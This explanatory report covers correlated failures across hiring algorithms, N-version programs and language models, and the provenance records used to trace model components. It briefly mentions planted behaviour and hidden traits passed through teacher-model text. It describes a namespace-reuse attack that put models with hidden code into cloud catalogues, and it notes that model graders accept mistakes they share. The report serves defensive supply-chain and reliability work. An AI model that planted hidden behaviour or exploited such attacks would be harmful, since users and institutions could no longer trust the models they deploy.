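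A shared algorithm is not necessarily more likely than separate ones to exclude an entire racial group from every job. Hedden and Raghavan point out that with separate algorithms, a group can miss out on every job without being at the bottom of every list. If we know nothing about the algorithms, the risk is the same either way. If we know that every available algorithm is severely biased against some group, sharing one is worse. The pymetrics models were not biased in random directions, since 82 positions fell below the line for Black applicants and only 4 for white applicants. Replacing them with models from many vendors would help if those models had different biases, but not if they were all trained on data from similar workforces.

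Even with a fixed number of jobs, the same people can be out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes this more likely, because any decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work. They say that a monoculture that judges people only on features they cannot change is a caricature. But pymetrics came close to that for 330 days at a time, because a new qualification would not alter the stored game results. It matters whether the same people stay out of work, even if total unemployment doesn't change, because a long spell without work can damage a person's health and make later employers warier.

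Sharing also helps some applicants. If all firms rank people the same way and make their offers at once, anyone who gets one offer gets them all and can take the job they like best. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that more correlation makes the outcome more efficient, but that inequality may grow if rankings are more correlated for one group than for another. Separate algorithms reward people who send more applications, and Hedden and Raghavan note that those people tend to be wealthier.

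They take the objections about information more seriously. Separate evaluations draw on more information about the candidates, which is why independent evaluators can beat a better algorithm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates and found that separate estimates led to better hires than one shared estimate of the same quality. A shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did better still, but someone must first produce those estimates, which Hedden and Raghavan admit may be impractical. Separate evaluations also help less if their errors are similar, a problem that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines in simulated hiring markets.

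Another objection, perhaps the most compelling to Hedden and Raghavan, is that if a shared algorithm underrates someone, no firm hires that person, so nobody discovers the mistake. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms identified good candidates more reliably than a single one of similar quality. Pooling the firms' initial information again made the shared algorithm competitive. A shared algorithm could also deliberately take chances on uncertain candidates, but an employer has little reason to accept a doubtful hire so that others can learn from it.

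Bana recommends that employers let a random selection of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. This would address Creel's concern about people who never reach a recruiter, and it would correct some of the mistakes that worry Hedden and Raghavan. It would also provide evidence about whether rejected applicants would have done the job well, which the pymetrics study lacks. The extra work for recruiters could be modest. An average position had about 1,000 applicants without a recommendation, so letting through 1% would give recruiters about ten more people to consider. If every employer did this, someone the models rejected for ten positions would have almost a 10% chance of reaching a recruiter at least once.

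## How much protection different models give

An employer that changes its hiring vendor, or a hospital that buys a second model to check the first, gains protection only if the two systems fail on different cases. Since the 1980s, engineers have tested whether separately made systems do so, first with ordinary programs and more recently with language models. These systems usually give some protection, but much less than they would if their failures were independent, and the gap is largest on the hardest cases.

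### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In multi-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. If three versions each failed on one input in 1,000, and failed independently, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²).

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out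 the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran every program on the same one million random inputs, which they equate to about twenty years of use, and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

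Some of the shared mistakes were geometry errors. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so local teaching does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

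Algirdas Avizienis, who helped propose the method, and several former students objected that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the programming process casual. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process, with rules to isolate the teams and explicit requirements for diversity. The critics expected such a process to remove most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

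In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They add that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not reported how often failures coincided. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, written by a method close to the critics' own, tested for independence and also rejected it.

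Neither experiment showed that voting is useless. The reply gives an average failure rate of about 40 in a million for groups of three programs, compared with 700 in a million for a single program, so voting made the system about 18 times as reliable. If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 1 failure in a million for a group of three. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

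### The same test with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

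Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Using different programming languages did little to prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

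Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs. Voting cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 and the maximum from 10,469 to 419. With voting, 11,844 of the 17,296 groups had no failures. However, 10,296 of those groups contained at least two programs that never failed, so the third could not have changed the outcome. Of the other 7,000 groups, 1,548 (22%) avoided failure because their programs failed on different inputs.

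In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared ways of adding variety to groups of programs that vote on an answer. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They then calculated the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The table gives their results for groups of five programs.

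| What the programs share or vary | All five the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using more than one model helped most, but voting still delivered less than half of the possible improvement. Failures coincided even more strongly on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed. Varying the prompt had little effect, but all three styles tested were sound: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Varying the prompt could matter much more if one of the prompts contained a mistake.

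### When two models give the same wrong answer

Two models can both get a question wrong but give different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

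Buying models from different companies helped less than one might hope. On the first leaderboard, models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy mattered far more, as the study's figures imply that two models matched about 13 points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. A hospital that picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get two unusually similar ones. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a direct link between the two.

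Assuming that models pick among the wrong options at random underestimates how often they would agree by chance, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose 80% of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 10% to each of the other two. If two models err independently and both get the question wrong, they will choose the same option 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

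Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match. They then multiplied the average estimate by the chance that both models in the pair are wrong when at least one is.

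If two models with error rates of 30% and 40% err independently, at least one is wrong in 58% of cases and both are wrong in 12%, so both are wrong in 21% of the cases where at least one is. If their answers match 66% of the time when both are wrong, the expected rate of identical errors in cases where at least one is wrong is 0.21 × 0.66, or about 14%. If the actual rate is 26%, the excess is 12 points out of a possible 86, or 0.14, which is close to the average that Tieman and Markou found.

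The correction accounts for tempting wrong options but not for hard questions. Its baseline is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, so when some questions are hard for most models, the extra joint errors count towards the excess. A wrong dose is just as dangerous to a patient when many models would choose it, so a hospital should also look at the uncorrected rate.

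Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that share fewer errors. How differently the models arranged their text was a better guide than differences in the meaning of their ordinary answers, which did not help. They measured arrangement with a file-compression program, after allowing for how often each character appeared. The excess was 0.167 for the pairs that were most alike by this measure and 0.086 for the least alike. The test uses only the models' output, so a customer could run it without a supplier's help, but nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

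### The problems that all 67 models got wrong

An institution using more than two models also needs to know the co-failure rate, the share of tasks that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models were wrong on 17 (5.2%) of 330 problems from MATH-500, a collection of mathematics questions.

Any system that returns one of the models' own answers would get those 17 problems wrong, so it could score at most 94.8%. This applies whether the system takes a vote, picks a model for each question or switches to a stronger model when a cheap one's answer seems uncertain. The best single model scored 83.6%, so perfect selection would add 11.2 points. A system that builds a new answer from parts of several could in principle exceed 94.8%.

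Real selection methods may capture very little of the possible gain. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen trained several programs to predict which model would get each question right. The best captured 9% of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chen also asked a language model to choose, and it sent every question to the model with the best overall record.

The co-failure rate is based on only 17 joint failures, so its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. On similar new problems, the limit could be anywhere from about 92% to 97%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a joint failure, and if five of the 17 were such mistakes, the rate would drop to 3.6%. The rate would also drop if a newer model solved some of the 17.

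Chen's other results rest on even fewer joint failures, and the groups of models differ between tasks.

| Task | All models wrong | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0% to 3% |
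| Graduate science, no options given | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

The two science rows use questions from the same collection. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, joint failures appeared where there had been none. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 52 models each guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is about 1 in 3 million. A lucky guess raises the theoretical limit but doesn't help anyone who can't tell which model guessed correctly. Nurses who ask an assistant about a dose rarely supply answer options, so the last row is probably closer to a hospital's situation, though none of these tasks tested medical advice, law or hiring. A hospital would also have far fewer than 67 models, and a smaller selection from the same group has a co-failure rate at least as high.

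### Why comparing pairs is not enough

Researchers often summarise how similar many models are by averaging the correlation between each pair's errors. An example shows what this average leaves out. Models A, B and C answer four questions, and the table lists which models get each one wrong.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors pile up | A, B, C | A | B | C |
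| Errors spread out | A, B | A, C | B, C | None |

In both rows, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on exactly one. Comparing pairs of models therefore cannot distinguish the rows, but the co-failure rate is 25% in the upper row and zero in the lower one. A low co-failure rate also does not guarantee that voting works well. The majority is right on three questions in the upper row but only one in the lower row, where a perfect selector would get all four right.

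Chen tested how much this matters for real models. One standard method assumes that a single hidden factor, such as difficulty, links all the models' errors and follows a bell curve. Fitted to the pairwise correlations, this method predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1%. A more detailed version that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. The observed rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times the first prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). An earlier version of the analysis put the ratio at 32 because it used a type of correlation unsuited to this method, so such comparisons can be far too high or too low.

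The gap widened as Chen added models. One would expect this if every model fails on some problems for a common reason. Suppose all models fail on the same 5% of problems, and each errs independently 20% of the time on the rest. Two models would both be wrong on 8.8% of problems, and five models would all be wrong on 5.03%. Adding more models could not bring the rate below 5%, but the bell-curve method would predict that it keeps falling towards zero.

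### Training predictors that do not fail together

A developer could also try to train several models that fail on different people, instead of choosing among finished ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* studies when this is possible with a single training dataset. It counts a joint failure only when all the models are wrong about the same person. This definition fits the case of a loan applicant who needs approval from only one of several banks.

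The simplest method is to train each predictor on its own part of the data. If each has probability q of being wrong about a given person, k predictors trained on separate samples are all wrong with probability qᵏ. If q is 20%, three predictors would all be wrong about that person 0.8% of the time. Keeping each predictor as accurate as it was before the data was split takes three times as much data.

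The paper's main theorem concerns predictors trained on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. It requires a training method that gives nearly the same prediction for a person when the seed stays the same and the data are drawn afresh. Let ρ be the largest chance that two such predictions differ. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the data will be such that

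chance that all k predictors are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 10%, ρ = 1% and three predictors, the bound is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of the datasets one might draw. A method chosen for its consistency produces variety because, if the data hardly affect the prediction for a given seed, most errors must come from the seed, and each new seed gives another chance to be right. According to the paper, such methods need so much data that splitting the data is more practical, unless the developer needs the consistency for another reason.

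No training method can make up for information missing from the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group of qualified people who look unlike the rest. A training sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case every predictor may reject everyone in it. With 5,000 applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%. The paper proves that in some cases no method can avoid this need for more data.

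The theorems cover yes-or-no predictions, not language models that write text. They also assume that each sample is a fair draw from the same population. Splitting a hospital's records in two removes the risk of relying on one unlucky sample, but if clerks have mislabelled one kind of patient for years, both halves will contain those errors. The theorems don't cover models fine-tuned from a common base, which the paper leaves to future work.

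### Which shared cause each change removes

Adding a very different second model does not protect a hospital from a mistake in a drug guide that both models read. To guard against that mistake, the hospital has to have the models read different guides.

| What the hospital varies | Shared cause it can remove | What can still fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Errors and planted behaviour particular to one model | Cases that are hard for all models; the same prompt or documents |
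| Prompt | A mistaken or outdated instruction | The model's own errors |
| Documents | A false, missing or outdated passage | Misreadings by the model; errors copied from one publisher to another |
| Supplier | Outages, faulty updates and price changes at one company | Everything in the model, if both suppliers run the same one |
| Human check | Errors that someone with the right knowledge can recognise | Errors in a reference that the checker also uses |

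Models with different names may have more in common than a buyer can see. For example, they may have been trained on text written by the same teacher model, and that text can carry hidden traits. Changing the supplier doesn't necessarily change the model. Using two cloud companies that run the same model protects a hospital from an outage at either one, but if the model gets a dose wrong, both will give the same wrong dose.

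Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for any of these changes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 people collected by asking a model each question 50 times. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. Using a second model to check answers is also imperfect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models used to grade other models' answers tended to overrate less accurate models, because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves.

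People can catch some model errors, but they cannot review every case. One solution is to run two models and send a case to a pharmacist only when their answers differ. Suppose each model is wrong in 5% of cases, both are wrong in 2%, and they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those. The pharmacist would review 6.8% of cases, and undetected errors would fall from 5% of cases with one model to 1.2%, if the pharmacist is always right.

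Older safety systems worked in a similar way. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals near Gothenburg that turned red whenever two separately written programs disagreed. This is easier than voting because nobody has to decide which program is right, but it requires a safe action to take when the programs disagree. Stopping a train is usually safe, but a patient in an emergency may not be able to wait for a pharmacist.

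### Variety within an institution and between institutions

A hospital that compares three models reduces its own errors, but if every other hospital compares the same three, the hospitals can still all fail together. Alternatively, each hospital could use one model, with different hospitals choosing different ones.

Suppose each of three models has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. A common cause that makes all three fail together accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that 1%, and their other failures are independent.

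| Arrangement | Chance that a particular hospital fails | Chance that at least a third fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals use one model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A third of hospitals use each model | 1% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| All hospitals take a vote of all three | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

Dividing the models among hospitals makes a complete failure much rarer, so ambulances will more often have somewhere to go. It doesn't lower any one hospital's risk, so a hospital has little reason to choose the less popular model. Voting does lower each hospital's risk, so a hospital might well pay for it, but every failure that remains affects all the hospitals. In both arrangements, the common cause accounts for nearly all the complete failures, so removing it would do far more good than adding a fourth model.

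*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates hiring by firms that use the same job description and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms shared one ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. If the rankings were random and independent, about 0.3% would get none. Some of the overlap between different models' rankings is reasonable, since firms filling the same job should agree about many of the applicants. A lower figure also means only that more people get an interview, not necessarily that more people get a job.

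### The costs, and how to check the benefit first

Using several models usually means relying partly on ones weaker than the best. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, a majority vote is right only 86.8% of the time, even if their errors are independent. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and found that voting scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. In a test with models of similar accuracy, however, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. Using different models at different institutions also means relying partly on weaker ones. If the best model errs in 2% of cases and the next best in 3%, moving half the hospitals to the second raises the average error rate to 2.5% every month, including months without a large-scale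 failure.

Using more suppliers also gives attackers more places to steal data from. A spare supplier helps during an outage because only one has to work, but a leak at any one supplier is enough to expose confidential records. If each supplier has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year, three independent suppliers have a 5.9% chance of at least one leak. Sending each patient's details to three suppliers' models to take a vote creates this risk for every patient.

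Repairs also take longer with three models than with one, because staff have to test each new edition of a drug guide with all three, and a correction to one model's prompt may not suit another. Shape of Code notes that writing N independent versions of a program costs around N times as much as writing one. AI has made the writing much cheaper, but someone still has to test and maintain each version. Knight and Leveson complain that hardly anyone had compared multi-version programming with spending the same money on better testing. A hospital also has to choose between paying for more models and paying for better testing.

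Before paying for a second or third model, a hospital can run the candidates on a few hundred past cases with known answers and count how often they all fail. It should include unusual cases, because models are most likely to fail together on those. A test of this size reveals little about rare faults. If 300 cases produce no joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without one. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that separate versions of software fail independently at the very low failure rates required when lives depend on it. For faults that rare, the hospital has to judge the risk of joint failure by what the models are made from, which it can do only if their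 suppliers keep reliable records and share them.

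## What provenance records can prove

Provenance records are verifiable records of where a component came from, who built it and what they built it from. A hospital needs them to find out whether its adapter has the same origins as a neighbouring hospital's, and a supplier needs them to find everyone who holds a faulty component. Each kind of record proves something different.

| Question | Record that can answer it | What could still be wrong |
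|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the publisher released? | Signature | The publisher released a bad file |
| How did the publisher build it? | Build attestation | A sound process used bad ingredients |
| What went into it? | Bill of materials or lineage record | The list is incomplete, or an ingredient has an unknown fault |
| Does it behave well? | None of these | Only testing and use can reveal a fault, and both can miss it |

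An adapter with flawless records could still misread doses. A malicious file can also have a genuine signature. In October 2026, for example, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed malware.

### Hashing and signing an adapter

Before the medical software company releases its adapter, a signing program computes a hash of every file. A hash is a short string that changes whenever the file does. The program lists the hashes, and the company signs the list with a private key that only it should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

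The hospital then checks its download with *model-signing 1.1.1*, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The tool first confirms that the signature is valid. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list, so even one altered weight makes the check fail. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the tool handles models of any format and size. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop it, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the standard.

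The hospital also has to know whose signature to expect. If it accepted a valid signature from anyone, an attacker could pass the check by signing the malicious file. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a version of the check in which the user names the expected signer. Sigstore is a free service that ties a signature to an identity, such as an email address or a particular build process, instead of a key that someone must guard for years. It also records each signing in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, so a company that watches the log can notice a signature it never made.

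A fingerprint identifies only exact copies. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that the fingerprint no longer matches after any change to the weights. If a hospital compresses the adapter to save memory, the new file will probably make the same mistakes but will have an unrelated fingerprint.

A hospital that uses a hosted model has no model file to check. Sharif notes in a draft internet standard that no production system signs each answer to show which model version produced it. A hospital investigating a wrong dose from last month may have only the supplier's word for which version was running.

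### A trusted name with a new owner

Many programs fetch a model by name and check nothing else. On Hugging Face, that name combines the author's account name and the model's title. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that after authors deleted their accounts, anyone could register the old account names and upload different models under the same titles.

An attacker can take over a model's name without users noticing. Suppose a small company, DentalAI, transfers its models to the firm that buys it. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so nobody has to change their programs. If DentalAI then deletes its old account, an attacker can register that name, and requests for the old model will go to the attacker's files. If DentalAI had deleted its models without transferring them, programs would have stopped working, which might have alerted someone.

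Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. Both catalogues still offered models whose authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered abandoned account names, uploaded models containing hidden code under them, and gained access to the computing environments where the catalogues ran the models. Google's environment was an isolated container with limited reach. The researchers removed the hidden code after the demonstrations. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

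An institution could therefore receive an attacker's model through Google or Microsoft without visiting Hugging Face. Google now scans daily for models with missing authors and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that users pin a model to an exact revision or keep a checked copy in storage they control. A new owner's files would not match the pinned revision, so the download should fail, which is safer than receiving the wrong model. A signature would help only if the program checked it against the original author's identity, because a check against the name's current owner would accept the attacker's signature.

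### Recording how a file was built

A build attestation is a signed statement of which source files and instructions a build system used to make a file. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how strong this evidence is.

| SLSA build level | What the supplier provides | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how it built the file | The supplier or an intruder could write a false record |
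| 2 | A record produced and signed by a hosted build service | A malicious build step might steal the signing key or interfere with other builds |
| 3 | The same, from a service that separates builds and keeps the key out of their reach | The service could faithfully build malicious source code |

Attestations are most useful against files that bypass the normal build, like the LiteLLM versions that attackers uploaded directly in March. Customers who required an attestation from the project's own build system would have rejected those files.

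Customers can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing the results. The equivalent for a model is repeating its training run, but a large run costs too much to repeat and may not produce identical weights, so someone has to collect the evidence during training. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several tools for this. One of them, AIBoMGen, produces a signed record of the datasets, computing environment and file fingerprints. *Position*, a paper from the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, explores using Sigstore to let publishers prove facts about their training data.

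These methods cannot be used on most models already in circulation, because their makers did not keep the necessary evidence. They also cannot show whether the data is good. A fingerprint can prove that the company trained its adapter on a particular file of 50,000 clinical notes, but not that the doses in those notes were right.

### Listing what went into it

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that software can search. The entry for the dosing adapter might contain this information:

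```
name:        renal-dosing-adapter
version:     2.3
supplier:    the medical software company
fingerprint: 9c41...e07b
parent:      base model, version 5
data:        clinical notes, March 2026 edition
```

SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for listing a system's components, originally covered ordinary software and later added fields for AI models and datasets. A supplier can also list a prompt or a skill as a file with a version and a fingerprint, though the formats suit some components better than others.

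| Component | What a signature can cover | What a bill of materials can list | What both can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The published text | Its author, version and source | A sentence pasted into another prompt |
| Agent skill | The instructions and scripts | Software packages the scripts use | Instructions the skill fetches later |
| Document collection | One fixed edition | Publishers, editions and dates | A false passage, or one added after the listing |
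| Adapter | The weight files | The base model and training data | Behaviour learned in training |

Document collections are particularly hard to trace because they change often and each answer uses only a few passages. The bill can show that an agency had the faulty housing handbook, but identifying the tenants who received the wrong rule requires the log of retrieved passages described earlier. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list provenance for retrieval as one of the field's open problems.

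A bill of materials is also only as accurate as its author's claims. Sharif notes that SPDX and CycloneDX describe a model's lineage without verifying it cryptographically. A signature on the bill of materials shows who made the claims, but not that the adapter came from version 5 of the base model.

### How complete the lists are

Erfan and colleagues used a tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool gathers whatever information a model's page provides and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

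Even that average flatters the records. The tool awards 20 points for basic fields that were present in every list, and the lowest score was 46.6. The individual fields are more informative:

| Information in the generated list | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
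| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |

Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although many model pages include one in ordinary prose. The study therefore measures how much information reaches the machine-readable list, not how much model authors wrote. The published count also omits a model's parent, the most important field for a recall, and many authors never declare one.

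Collecting information during development may work better. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that draws on training logs and project files and uses a small language model to write descriptions. In a preliminary test on eight projects, its developers rated 91% of the 124 fields it produced as perfect or good. They rated only what the tool produced, so this figure can't be compared with the completeness score above.

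Component lists for ordinary software have existed longer than those for AI, but they are still unreliable. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) tested four tools on 600 projects in Python, Java and JavaScript, and a different tool was best at identifying licences in each language. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found poor accuracy overall and warns that this undermines searches for vulnerable packages. Published lists are no longer rare. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) cites one study that found 186 projects with published lists and a later one that collected 78,612 different lists from a large software archive. The two studies searched differently, so the gap between their counts does not measure growth.

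### Inferring a parent from the weights

When nobody recorded a model's parent, investigators can look for traces of the parent in the model's weights. Identifying the parent can matter for security. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attack prompts designed for a base model work better on models fine-tuned from it than attack prompts designed for unrelated models do.

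Thakur and Khoury's method compares two models layer by layer. It multiplies a layer's output matrix by its input matrix to get M = W_out W_in. Someone hiding a copied model could shuffle the units between these matrices, which changes the files but not the model's answers. If the matrix P describes the shuffle, the product becomes

W_out Pᵀ P W_in = W_out W_in,

because PᵀP undoes the shuffle. The comparison therefore gives the same result as before.

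Training tends to give M a large component along the identity matrix I, so even unrelated models have this in common. The method subtracts that component, leaving R = M − (tr(M)/d)I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. It then measures how closely the two models' R matrices point in the same direction. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

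In a test on small language models with about 30 million weights, all 21 related pairs scored higher than any of the 24 unrelated pairs. The method also correctly identified three of ten public models as relatives of LLaMA-2 and the other seven as sharing only its design. However, it cannot show which of two related models was derived from the other.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares a model with 37 known base models. It reads samples of the weights, typically 100 to 300 megabytes instead of a full 15-gigabyte download, and takes about two minutes. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on models whose developers had documented the parent. It identified the right parent in all 13 scored cases and made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

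These are good results from a small test. With 13 successes out of 13, the true success rate could be as low as about 79%, and with no errors in 107 comparisons, the false-match rate could be nearly 3%. It is somewhat reassuring that the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.66, well below the tool's threshold of 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold cautiously because a false match could lead to a public accusation of copying. They cite a 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived a model from one of Alibaba's, a claim Huawei denied.

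The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. For one merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But it needs a list of possible parents, and it found no match for a model whose developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48.

Neither method can detect distillation, because a student model trained from scratch inherits none of its teacher's weights. Methods that examine a model's output may provide clues. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models using 250 test inputs and works even when they share no weights, but it is meant only to suggest links for further investigation. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses the probabilities that models assign to given answers to infer which model came first. A hospital could use this method on a hosted model only if the supplier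 revealed those probabilities.

### Recalling an adapter from 50 hospitals

Suppose the medical software company discovers that version 2.3 of its adapter sometimes reads "0.5 mg" as "5 mg". Twenty of the 50 hospitals in a region have that version, but they got it in different ways.

| How the hospital got the adapter | Hospitals | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded it under its own name | 8 | The hospital's list of direct components |
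| Bought a product containing another company's module, which contains the adapter | 7 | A list that includes components of components |
| Copied the file and renamed it | 3 | The file's fingerprint |
| Received a renamed model with the adapter merged into its weights | 2 | A record of the merge, or a comparison of weights |

With complete records, each hospital searches for the adapter's fingerprint and anything made from the adapter. All 20 affected hospitals find it and switch it off within a day, and the other 30 know they are unaffected.

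If records stop at direct dependencies, only the first eight hospitals find the adapter that day. The seven with the purchased product have to ask its supplier, which has to ask the maker of the module, and this might take two weeks. The five with renamed copies find nothing when they search by name.

Searching every stored file for the fingerprint would find three of those five, even if nobody had recorded where the files came from. It would miss the two merged models, because merging changes the weights of the base model. An investigator who had the original base model could subtract its weights from the merged ones. By the LoRA formula given earlier, the difference should be (α/r)BA, the adapter's contribution, though compression or further training would make the match less exact. Without this comparison, the hospitals would have to run test cases through their systems. Suppose that takes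 six weeks.

If each affected hospital gives one wrong dose a week until it finds the adapter, the totals are:

| Records available | Found in a day | Found in two weeks | Found in six weeks | Wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 20 | 0 | 0 | about 3 |
| Direct dependencies, plus a fingerprint search | 11 | 7 | 2 | about 28 |
| Direct dependencies, searched by name | 8 | 7 | 5 | about 45 |
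| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 120 |

The third row is probably too optimistic. A hospital that treats a partial list as complete and finds nothing in it may assume that it is safe and never run the tests. The wrong doses would then continue.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to keep some of these records. Companies have had to report security problems since September 11, 2026. Most other requirements, including drawing up a bill of materials, apply from December 11, 2027.

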